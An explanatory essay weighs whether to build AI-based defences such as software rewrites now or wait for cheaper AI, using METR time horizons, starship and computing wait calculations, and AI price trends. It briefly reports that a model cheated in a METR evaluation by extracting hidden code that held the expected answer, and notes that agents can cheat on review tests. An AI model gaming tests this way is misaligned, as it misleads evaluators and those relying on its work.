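# Building AI-based defences now or waiting for stronger AI to build them

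## What the choice is about

Defences against dangerous uses of AI include repaired software, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and tools that help large groups make better decisions. People can build them now with existing AI, or later with AI that may do the same work far more cheaply. The choice is difficult because the dangers come from the same technology and grow while the defenders wait.

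Suppose a charity maintains software for reading image files that volunteers wrote in the 1990s. They wrote it in C, a programming language in which one mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take control of the machine. The software is now used in browsers, hospital scanners and cash machines. The charity has enough money to pay for programmers and AI systems to rewrite it this year, or it could wait a year and perhaps do it for a tenth of the price. But attackers' tools would also improve during that year, because an AI system that can find a flaw in order to fix it can also find it for someone who wants to exploit it.

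In an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised the hopeful possibility that defenders could use AI systems that are good at finding such flaws to check critical software first, and patch it before anyone attacks. Whether they would finish before an attack depends on several lengths of time, which are easy to confuse.

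### The terms

A defence is a tool, repair or institution that lowers the harm from a dangerous capability. The rewritten image reader is one example. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers a wide range of others, including AI forecasters, automated negotiation, systems that verify treaties, and monitoring for new pandemic pathogens.

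The systems that the charity can use today are current AI. Stronger AI means later systems that do the same defensive work faster, better or at lower cost, and current AI is weak only by that comparison. From either the charity would be buying AI labour, which is simply work that AI systems do. Computing power and price limit how much of it anyone can have, and so does access, since a developer may keep its best model to itself. The sums are no longer small. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reported that the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task of many steps by itself.)

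Build time runs from the start of the work to a working version. For the image reader, stronger AI might cut it from a year to a week. Deployment time runs from the working version to protection in actual use. AI may help much less with this, because the maker of the hospital scanner has to test the new code and the hospital has to install it. The threat date is when attackers can use the capability that the defence is meant to counter. For the charity, that is the day when AI becomes good enough and cheap enough to find the flaws in its software. Nobody will announce that day in advance, and the attackers may well not disclose it afterwards.

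### How fast the tools improve

The benefit of waiting a year depends on how quickly AI gets better at building defences. The usual measure of AI progress is the task time horizon, which METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates this by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's successes and failures and finding where the curve crosses 50%. A stricter version uses 80%.

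METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, warns against two common misreadings of the horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The agent also doesn't have the same 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is fairly good news for defenders, because a few trial runs will show which repairs the AI can handle.

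Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimates of AI time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to some 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and left METR with little evidence of its upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

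Measuring the horizon has since become harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had run on the same test software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's update of 20 November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. So the 12-hour estimate is usable for early 2026, though its interval is very wide, and anybody who quotes an exact horizon well above 16 hours from the same set of tasks is claiming too much.

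The rate of growth matters more to the charity than the level. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that it may have doubled every four months in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. That estimate came before METR corrected, in March, a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a wait of *t* months multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). A year's wait then multiplies the length of task that AI can manage by about 3 at the slowest of these rates, 8 at the middle one and 17 at the fastest, so the case for waiting depends heavily on which rate holds.

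A further reason for caution is that METR's tasks are tidy. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they need no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a program can score the result. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. According to OpenAI figures reported by iXBT, agents in the company's own laboratory now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That is far short of succeeding at half of all twelve-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), concludes from data of this kind that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

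He has a strong case on the level of success, but the same figures support him less on growth, since the two rates have risen from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over, so part of the rise could come from better delegation. The variation between tasks is perhaps more useful to a defender than either trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching over a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. Rewriting an image reader, with its old behaviour available as a check, looks like the sort of job METR measures, but getting hospitals to install the new version does not.

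### The critical period

One reason to wait is that tools improve steadily. Another is that there may be a period of months or years when AI speeds up research sharply but people can still direct it. This is the critical period, which Cotra calls "crunch time". She worries that by default it might last only about twelve months before AI becomes too powerful to control. She hopes that society could use that time to redirect a great deal of AI labour from improving AI to building defences. She says this can work only if the period lasts at least six months or a year, people notice that it is coming, and the AI of the time is good at something besides AI research.

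AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Its main result is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and finds that human researchers remain in control. Taking more than benchmark scores into account, METR's best guess is that the pace has doubled, and it would not be surprised by anything between 1.3 and 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

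Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it had not reached that threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who has since moved to METR, as saying that the company now appears to have crossed it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and what remains concerns one company. OpenAI's numbers point to a smaller speed-up. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. That difference is about a sixth, much less than a doubling, although the two comparisons use different baselines and so do not strictly contradict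 each other. A funder who had planned to hold money back for the critical period should probably take seriously the possibility that the time to spend it has come or is close, but should not treat the date as settled.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters predates today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-run future. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and his colleagues developed the idea into a principle for those who fund and govern research. They stressed that a protective technology does the most good if it is available when the risky one appears. In his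 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more activist version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He urged people to build technologies that favour defence over attack, and to prefer those that do not concentrate power.

These arguments are about which technology should come first and leave open when to start. Someone who fully agrees with Bostrom could still wonder whether the charity should begin its rewrite in January, if the labour may cost a tenth as much by the following Christmas.

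### The answers people give

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who say their proposal is related to both of these traditions, want people to accelerate work on selected defensive tools now. They do not think anyone can speed up an important application by decades, but when progress is rapid, a few months may be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the dangerous one it counters. They also accept that some work can wait because it would soon be obsolete if done now.

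Cotra puts more weight on the critical period. She thinks a large funder should prepare to move much of its spending from human salaries to AI labour once AI is good enough at the work, and should keep testing whether it is. She also thinks that people should meanwhile do the work that AI will be least able to speed up, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what work can safely be put off. They accept that later AI will far outdo some early efforts, and they see little point in those. They would start now on problems that will arrive before AI can help with them, and on opportunities that will be gone by then.

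Hardly anyone argues that all the work should wait, and that position is not on this list. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar view, that people should solve alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) and leave the rest to the superintelligence that follows, but they attribute it to an imagined sceptic in order to answer it. Cotra, whose plan relies most on later AI, says outright that people should not put off all work until crunch time. The dispute is over which work to do early, how much of it, and when.

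The charity could also split its work. This year it could pay for thorough tests that any future rewrite must pass and repair the few parts of the code that attackers are most likely to reach, leaving most of the rewriting for later. Cotra and Vaintrob might both approve of that plan but disagree about whether it should take a tenth of the budget or most of it.

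## When waiting for faster tools finishes a job sooner

How much of its rewriting the charity should put off depends partly on arithmetic, because a job begun later with faster tools can finish before the same job begun today. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 science fiction story "Far Centaurus", travellers spend 500 years flying to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them have already settled there. People thinking about starships and computers have worked out short calculations for how long to wait.

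### Starships and computers

Would-be interstellar travellers have a reason to stay at home as long as they expect somebody to build a faster ship and overtake them, and their descendants may have the same reason a century later. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem the incentive trap. He addressed it with the wait calculation, which finds the start date that gives the earliest finish when tools keep improving. His example, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is a journey of six light years, roughly the distance to Barnard's Star. At 150 kilometres a second, about ten times the speed of a present-day probe, it would take 12,000 years, according to the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams. If growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip then takes 145 years. Later ships will overtake anyone who leaves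 much before that date, while people who leave after it will arrive later because the extra speed no longer makes up for the extra wait.

Kennedy (2013) explained that the 1.4% is annual growth in available power, not speed. Speed rises only with the square root of power, so it grows by about 0.7% a year and doubles about once a century. He also found that the best wait becomes about 967 years if the ship is slower at the outset.

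Appell (2020), in *Q: When should we launch a spaceship to another star system?*, recalculated the problem for Proxima Centauri and got a wait of 852 years and a trip of 144. He admits that he first tried to minimise only the trip time. This is a natural but serious mistake, because the trip gets shorter with every year of waiting, so the ship would never leave. A planner has to minimise the total of the wait and the trip. Similarly, a charity that tried only to minimise build time would never start.

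Computer users had faced the same problem earlier. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and three colleagues asked when a researcher with a fixed budget should buy a computer and begin a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. At that rate, a calculation that would take 40 months on a computer bought today finishes at about the same time if the researcher waits two years and then buys a new one.

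A shorter wait is even better. For a calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's machine, the best plan is to wait a year, buy a new computer and run it for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months overall. Gottbrath and his colleagues also found that any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes earliest if it starts immediately.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, went back to starships but used a much faster growth in speed than Kennedy had assumed. He compared a steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about one metre a second, with the space probe Voyager 1, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second in 2015. Between those dates, speed grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, travellers facing a trip that would take 100 years today should wait 33 years before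 leaving, and they would arrive about 55 years from now.

Heller also found a threshold, apparently without knowing that the Arizona astronomers had already found theirs. If a ship could reach its target within about 22 years at today's speed, there is no point in waiting for a faster one. Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, a limit Kennedy had left aside, so Heller modelled growth in the ship's energy instead. This makes the best launch date earlier. In his 100-year example, the date moves only from 33.1 years to 32.8, because a ship launched then would still travel well below light speed.

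### The rule when tools are fixed at the start

All of these results follow from one formula. Suppose a job would take *W* months at today's speed, and the speed of the available tools grows at a steady rate *g*, so that tools in month *s* are exp(*gs*) times as fast as today's. (Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes it.) A doubling time of *d* months corresponds to *g* = ln 2/*d*. If a team begins in month *s* and keeps the same tools until the end, the work takes *W*·exp(−*gs*) months, and the job ends in month

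*s* + *W*·exp(−*gs*).

Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term. It takes roughly *gW*·exp(−*gs*) months off the second. The team gains by waiting as long as that saving is more than a month, and it should start when the two are equal, which happens when

*s* = ln(*gW*)/*g*.

At that point the remaining work takes 1/*g* months, however big the job was to begin with. So the team should wait until the tools can do the job in 1/*g* months and then start. If the job would already take less time than that, the team should start at once.

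The quantity 1/*g* is about 1.44 times the doubling time. A doubling every 18 months gives the 26 months of Gottbrath and colleagues, and a doubling every 15 years gives Heller's 22 years. A doubling every century gives 144 years, which is within a year of the length of Kennedy's best trip.

Suppose the charity wants to rewrite everything it maintains, not only the image reader, and the whole job would take 36 months with current AI. Suppose also that AI's speed at this work doubles every four months, a generous assumption in line with the middle of METR's estimates for task length. Then *g* is 0.173 a month, 1/*g* is 5.8 months, and the best time to start is month 10.6. The charity would finish in month 16.3, less than half the 36 months it would need if it started today and kept today's tools.

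The exact start date matters little. Starting in month 12 would finish the job only about five days later than starting on the best date. Faster progress can shorten the best wait, because the tools become good enough sooner. The best start for this job would be month 12.8 if the doubling took seven months, but month 9.2 if it took three.

AI developers face a version of this choice when they train large models, which can take months on thousands of chips. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) fixed the deadline instead and asked when a developer should buy chips and begin training to get the most computing for its money. The best length for the run is again 1/*g*. This is about three and a half years if only the chips improve, but about six and a half months if training methods also improve and budgets rise. Epoch AI later put the limit at about nine months,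 allowing only for better chips and methods.

Few developers seem to plan this way. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tested the idea on 95 past training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which was within all but the tightest of the predicted limits. But the chips were on average about two and a half years old, so developers got roughly half the computing per dollar that the best available chips would have given them. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the author that progress in chips and methods was too hard to predict to plan around. The rule is therefore more useful as a check on very long projects than as a way of choosing which month to start.

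### When the team can replace its tools

Ethan Mollick applied Kennedy's question to AI projects in January 2024, in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. But teams on most AI projects would wait too long if they also used the starship formula, because a starship's crew cannot change engines halfway, while a team that rents access to a model can usually switch to the next one on the day it comes out and keep the code it has already written.

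With replaceable tools the speed of work rises throughout the project. To find the finish, add up the work done in each month from the start, month *s*, to the end, month *T*. In units of what today's tools do in a month, the total is

(exp(*gT*) − exp(*gs*))/*g*.

The job is done when this equals *W*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(exp(*gs*) + *gW*)/*g*.

With replaceable tools, the charity finishes its 36-month job in month 11.4 if it starts today and in month 12.7 if it starts six months late. The table compares fixed and replaceable tools for several start dates, still assuming that tool speed doubles every four months.

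| Start (month) | Finish with fixed tools | Finish with replaceable tools | Months of work with replaceable tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| 10.6 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 16.5 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 0.5 |

If a team can switch to better tools as they arrive, starting early never makes it finish later. A team that starts today can do in month six whatever a team starting then could do, and it will already have done part of the job. At worst, it discards all its early work and finishes at the same time as the later team. This assumes that the early work doesn't use up the money needed for the rest, and that nobody feels obliged to build on it if it is bad.

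But starting early gains little time. In its first six months the charity would complete about 29% of the job. By the end of the project AI works more than seven times as fast as it did at the beginning, so a late starter can do the same work in about five or six weeks. At first, each month of delay puts back the finish by only about four days. This rises over time, and by month 24 a further month of delay puts back the finish by nearly a month.

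Starting late delays small jobs more than large ones. The image reader alone, a year's work with current AI, would be finished in month 6.5 if the charity began today and in month 9.2 if it began six months later. That 2.7-month delay is about twice the delay for the job three times its size. If the charity has to put something off, it should probably put off the largest piece of work.

In the Alignment Forum comments on *The longest training run*, one reader raised the objection about replaceable tools, asking whether companies would not simply move a partly trained model to new hardware. Another gave the example of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA. By this commenter's account, a later competitor with a faster method forced the project to change its own method midway, and the two finished a first draft at basically the same time. This is only one version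 of a complicated history, but it shows how an early starter who is willing to switch can avoid being overtaken as van Vogt's travellers were, though the early start gave the public project little lead.

Some projects fall between the two cases. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation in which a developer can add new chips during a training run but must keep the training method it began with. The best length for such a run was 10.2 months, compared with the three and a half years they had found for runs where the method doesn't matter. The charity might be in a similar position if it could change AI models every month but had chosen an awkward structure for the new software in the first week. Whether waiting helps depends on how much of the early work the better tools can use.

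### What a delay saves

If waiting six months delays the charity's finish by only 1.3 months, it needs another reason to start now or wait. The main reason to wait is money. If the charity spends the same amount on AI and staff in each month it works, starting today means paying for 11.4 months, while starting six months late means paying for 6.7, about 41% less. Starting a year late cuts the bill by about 71% and delays the finish by almost four months. The charity could spend the savings on another defence, or keep its programmers on other repairs while it waits. Constant monthly spending is a simplification, and the actual savings would depend on how quickly AI labour gets cheaper.

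Renting strengthens the financial case for waiting. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents chips has an incentive to wait as long as possible, then run a large number at once just before the deadline. A defender who rents AI labour could try the same with many copies of an agent. This approach is limited because parts of a large job depend on one another, a thousand agents cannot all edit the same file, and other people may want the same computing power at the same time.

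*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms adopt AI, has a similar result. Faster expected progress can make AI more attractive to a firm while making full deployment today less attractive relative to waiting. The paper adds that this is "not an argument for delay in general", because a firm that deploys now starts earning from it straight away and may learn from using it. Similarly, a defender who finishes early is protected in the meantime, which a comparison of bills does not count.

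### Work speed, growth and deadlines

The least reliable number in the charity's calculation is *g*. The four-month doubling comes from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete rather than how fast it works. An agent whose horizon grows from four hours to eight may do two-hour tasks no faster than before, but become able to do some eight-hour tasks that it used to fail. The gain in speed is therefore less than a doubling for some jobs, and the formula doesn't apply to jobs that current AI cannot do until AI becomes able to do them.

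There are few direct measurements of speed. In July, METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on how much AI accelerates AI research and found flaws in the main sources. Most benchmarks of research work have no human results for comparison, or have them for only one or two lengths of time, and many of the tasks are unlike the work at leading laboratories. Comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI would be ideal, but METR considers it very difficult to estimate the effect accurately in an experiment.

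*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which experienced programmers working with AI spent only about 4% of their time waiting for its output, measured on 44 tasks with usable screen recordings. An equally capable model that answered instantly would have saved them at most that 4%. They spent the rest of their time on work that AI can shorten only by being more capable, or perhaps cannot shorten at all. The share spent waiting is probably higher today, because programmers now leave agents to work alone for much longer.

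Even a modest amount of such work changes how much a late start delays the finish. Suppose that six of the charity's 36 months are spent agreeing with browser makers and hospitals on what the new software must do, that this has to come first, and that AI doesn't speed it up. Starting today then means finishing in month 12.0, and starting six months late means finishing in month 14.9. The late start now delays the finish by 2.9 months instead of 1.3, although five-sixths of the job is unchanged.

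Growth may also slow down or stop. If AI stopped getting faster in month six, the charity that started today would finish in month 15.0, and the one that started in month six would finish in month 18.7. A charity that had the same forecast as those two but followed the rule for fixed tools and waited until month 10.6 would finish in month 23.3.

Heller warns that small changes in the assumed growth rate greatly change the predictions, and his own data illustrate the problem. NASA launched Voyager 1 in the 1970s, but his growth curve assigns its speed to 2015. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that nothing had supported the exponential trend for forty years. Someone who had postponed a mission in 1980 because of that curve would have gained very little by 2015. AI's recent record of improvement is much better than that of rockets, but also much shorter.

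Kennedy thought long-run growth was resilient, but he argued that travellers should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough that would beat the general trend, and that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change. Waiting also causes a problem if everybody does it. A reader of the earlier Centauri Dreams discussion had run a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982, and reckoned that his old $400 home computer could now repeat it in under two hours. He wrote that waiting would have suited him only because other people were building the hardware, and that if all the buyers had waited, the sales that paid for faster computers would have collapsed. The charity is too small a customer for this to matter, because AI companies will go on improving their models whether or not it waits.

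Finally, a defence has a deadline, whereas a starship can reach Barnard's Star a year late without much harm. If attackers will be able to find the flaws in the charity's software from month 12, starting today produces a working new version about two weeks before then, and starting in six months produces one about three weeks after. In either case, hospitals would still have to install it.

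## How fast AI labour for defensive work is getting cheaper

The charity saves money by waiting only if a finished repair will cost less next year than it does now. Most reports of falling AI prices track the price of a million tokens, which is the easiest figure to collect because AI companies charge by the token (a chunk of text no longer than a short word). But one model may need ten times as many tokens as another for the same job, or fail and have to start again, so the price of a completed task can change quite differently from the price of tokens. The charity ultimately wants a defence in use, and the price of that also includes paying the people who check the new code and get it into browsers and scanners.

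### The price of a token

For six benchmarks, Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price of a model that reached a given score. In March 2023, the original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, outperformed GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions at $0.12 per million tokens. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4's score on those questions fell by a factor of about 40 per year. For other scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last.

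Buyers get price falls like these only by switching models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Among models of equal capability, including new ones, prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). A new model usually launches at about the same price as the models it surpasses, so a customer who stays with last year's model misses nearly all the benefit.

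Zhu's 40% annual fall is also far smaller than Epoch AI's factor of 40. One reason is that Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers every model on the price lists, regardless of how much it is used. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found a fall by a factor of about 7 a year, or about 21 when Zhu gave more weight to the models people used most. The 40% estimate also depends on the benchmarks, six of which showed signs that newer models might have seen the questions in training. It ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on whether Zhu included those six and how the index allowed for errors in measuring capability.

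The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so by this measure, anyone who waited through those seven months for list prices to drop would have gained nothing.

### The price of a completed task

Token prices have become a poorer guide since companies introduced reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the organisation's own token data leave these models out. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025.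 Then they fitted the equation

log(price of the run) = *b*₀ + *b*₁·logit(score) + *b*₂·*t*,

where *t* is time and the logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where progress is hardest to see. The coefficient *b*₂ is the rate at which the price changes when the score stays the same. For their main estimate, they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The average was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software and the closest of the three to the charity's work, but that estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 21 prices for 19 models. When they included models that were poor value, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two.

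A later estimate, in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is higher. Using five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman estimated that prices had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of an OpenAI model from January 2025 that scored 75% on a science benchmark at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for about 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye also say the trend goes back five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones.

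The most useful finding for deciding when to start is that the price of an AI ability falls more slowly the longer AI has had it. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when AI first reaches it. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on the science questions, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

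If AI first became able to rewrite the image reader last week, at a cost of $50,000, waiting three months might cut the cost to $17,000. If AI has been able to do it for two years, the same wait would leave the cost at $34,000.

Zhu could not confirm that completed tasks got cheaper. In the series starting in April 2025, the price rose about 36% a year. In a second, from September 2025, it more than doubled each year, and in a third, from March 2026, it fell by 38%. The three series also used different statistical windows, and all their uncertainty intervals included the possibility of no change. The main problem was that Zhu had token counts from only a single measurement in summer 2026 and had to apply them to all the earlier months. Zhu withdrew the per-task result of an earlier version of the paper for lack of evidence. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate,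 so they do not refute that estimate either. They do show that a planner could easily get very different answers from a short series by choosing a different starting month.

Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions rather than the long jobs that make up defensive work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closer to the charity's problem by calculating a time horizon with a spending limit. A success counted only if the model cost no more than a set fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, from a quarter down to one thirty-second. The models failed more often on longer tasks, but when they succeeded, they were more likely to stay under the limit on long tasks than on short ones. This suggests that for large jobs like the charity's, the risk of failure is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

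The cost of using the best available model has meanwhile gone up. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year on their benchmarks, because the leading models were larger and did more reasoning. When they held spending constant, progress on the science questions was only about half as fast. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on a set of visual puzzles. A charity can therefore expect to pay less over time for a repair that an ordinary model can make, but if it always uses the newest model, its costs may rise every year.

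### Why prices fall

Some causes of the fall are more durable than others. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose sellers have little room for profit because anyone can download and run them. They then removed the effect of falling chip prices. The remaining fall, a factor of about 3 per year, came from better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a factor of 3.22 per year for the same component, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

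AI labour is getting cheaper partly because developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a rough estimate that using 10 to 100 times more computing for training makes a model about 10 times cheaper to use. Developers also use distillation, which means training small models on the output of large ones. In Epoch AI's example of the combined effect, scoring about 27% on a mathematics benchmark took 43 million tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

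Epoch AI expects that the fall in prices could slow down. There is probably a size below which a model cannot do varied, many-step work, however well its developer trains it. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. This brittleness matters more to the charity than to most customers, because an attacker may be able to exploit a rewrite that fails on one unusual image file.

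Competition is a less dependable cause of falling prices. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that part of the fall is a subsidy, because AI companies are selling at a loss with investors' money. The size of that part can't be determined from any of the published series, which record what companies charge rather than their costs. If investors lose patience or computing power becomes scarce, prices could rise for a while even as the technology improves.

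### The work that stays expensive

Another reader of the same article thought the price of finished work would fall by much less than a factor of 13 a year, because it also covers failed attempts, the software around the model, and the person who approves the result. There is some evidence for this in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. He et al. (2026) describe developers who came to produce more than people could review.

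Review is probably only part of the explanation. Programmers may also use AI for experiments they never meant to release, and new software doesn't always attract users. But a defender who measured progress by lines of code would badly overestimate it, because a repair makes people safer only after someone releases it and others install it.

The effect on costs follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than people hope. The part of the job that does not improve limits the gain for the whole. Suppose human work makes up a share *h* of the cost of a defence, and AI labour makes up the rest. If AI labour becomes *k* times cheaper and the human work costs the same as before, the new cost as a share of the old is

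*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*.

As AI labour gets cheaper, the total cost of defensive work approaches the cost of the human labour it still needs. If human review makes up 40% of the original cost, cheaper AI labour can reduce the total by a factor of at most 2.5, even if it becomes free.

The table applies this to a job that costs $100 today, showing what it would cost once AI labour became cheaper by the factor in the left-hand column.

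| Fall in the price of AI labour | 10% human work | 40% human work | 70% human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (Zhu's 40%) | $64 | $76 | $88 |
| 3 times | $40 | $60 | $80 |
| 5 times | $28 | $52 | $76 |
| 10 times | $19 | $46 | $73 |
| 13 times | $17 | $45 | $72 |
| Free | $10 | $40 | $70 |

For the job with 40% human work, whether AI labour gets 5 or 13 times cheaper a year changes the cost after a one-year wait by only about $7. A planner who doesn't know the human share of the job could be wrong by much more. The table also weakens the case for a long wait. If AI labour gets 10 times cheaper every year, waiting one year saves $54 on this job, and waiting a second year saves about $5 more.

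These figures may even be too optimistic, because they are based on a fixed amount of human work. If cheap AI produces twice as much code for each release and people have to read all of it, review will cost more. The charity could avoid some of this by asking for small changes, but only if it doesn't accept every rewrite a cheap agent offers.

### Whether AI will take over the review

The limit in Amdahl's law holds only while people do the checking, and some work hardly needs that now. A program can mark most of the benchmarks behind the price series above, so those series mainly show what happens to costs when checking is almost free. The charity can partly automate its checks of the image reader by running the old and new versions on millions of files and asking a person to look only where the results differ. This would miss any security flaw that both versions share, but it would remove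 a great deal of routine reading.

Cheaper AI labour also makes more checking affordable. If the price falls tenfold, the charity can have ten agents check each change for the price of one today. Better agents should also make fewer mistakes, and agents seem to be improving quickly, judging by the rising success rates at OpenAI.

However, ten copies of one model may all miss the same mistake, and an agent can cheat on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR evaluated it. Cases like that make a passed test weaker evidence that the work is sound, and somebody has to make the tests hard to cheat. This is a serious problem for a defence, because the review is meant to find flaws that an intelligent adversary could exploit.

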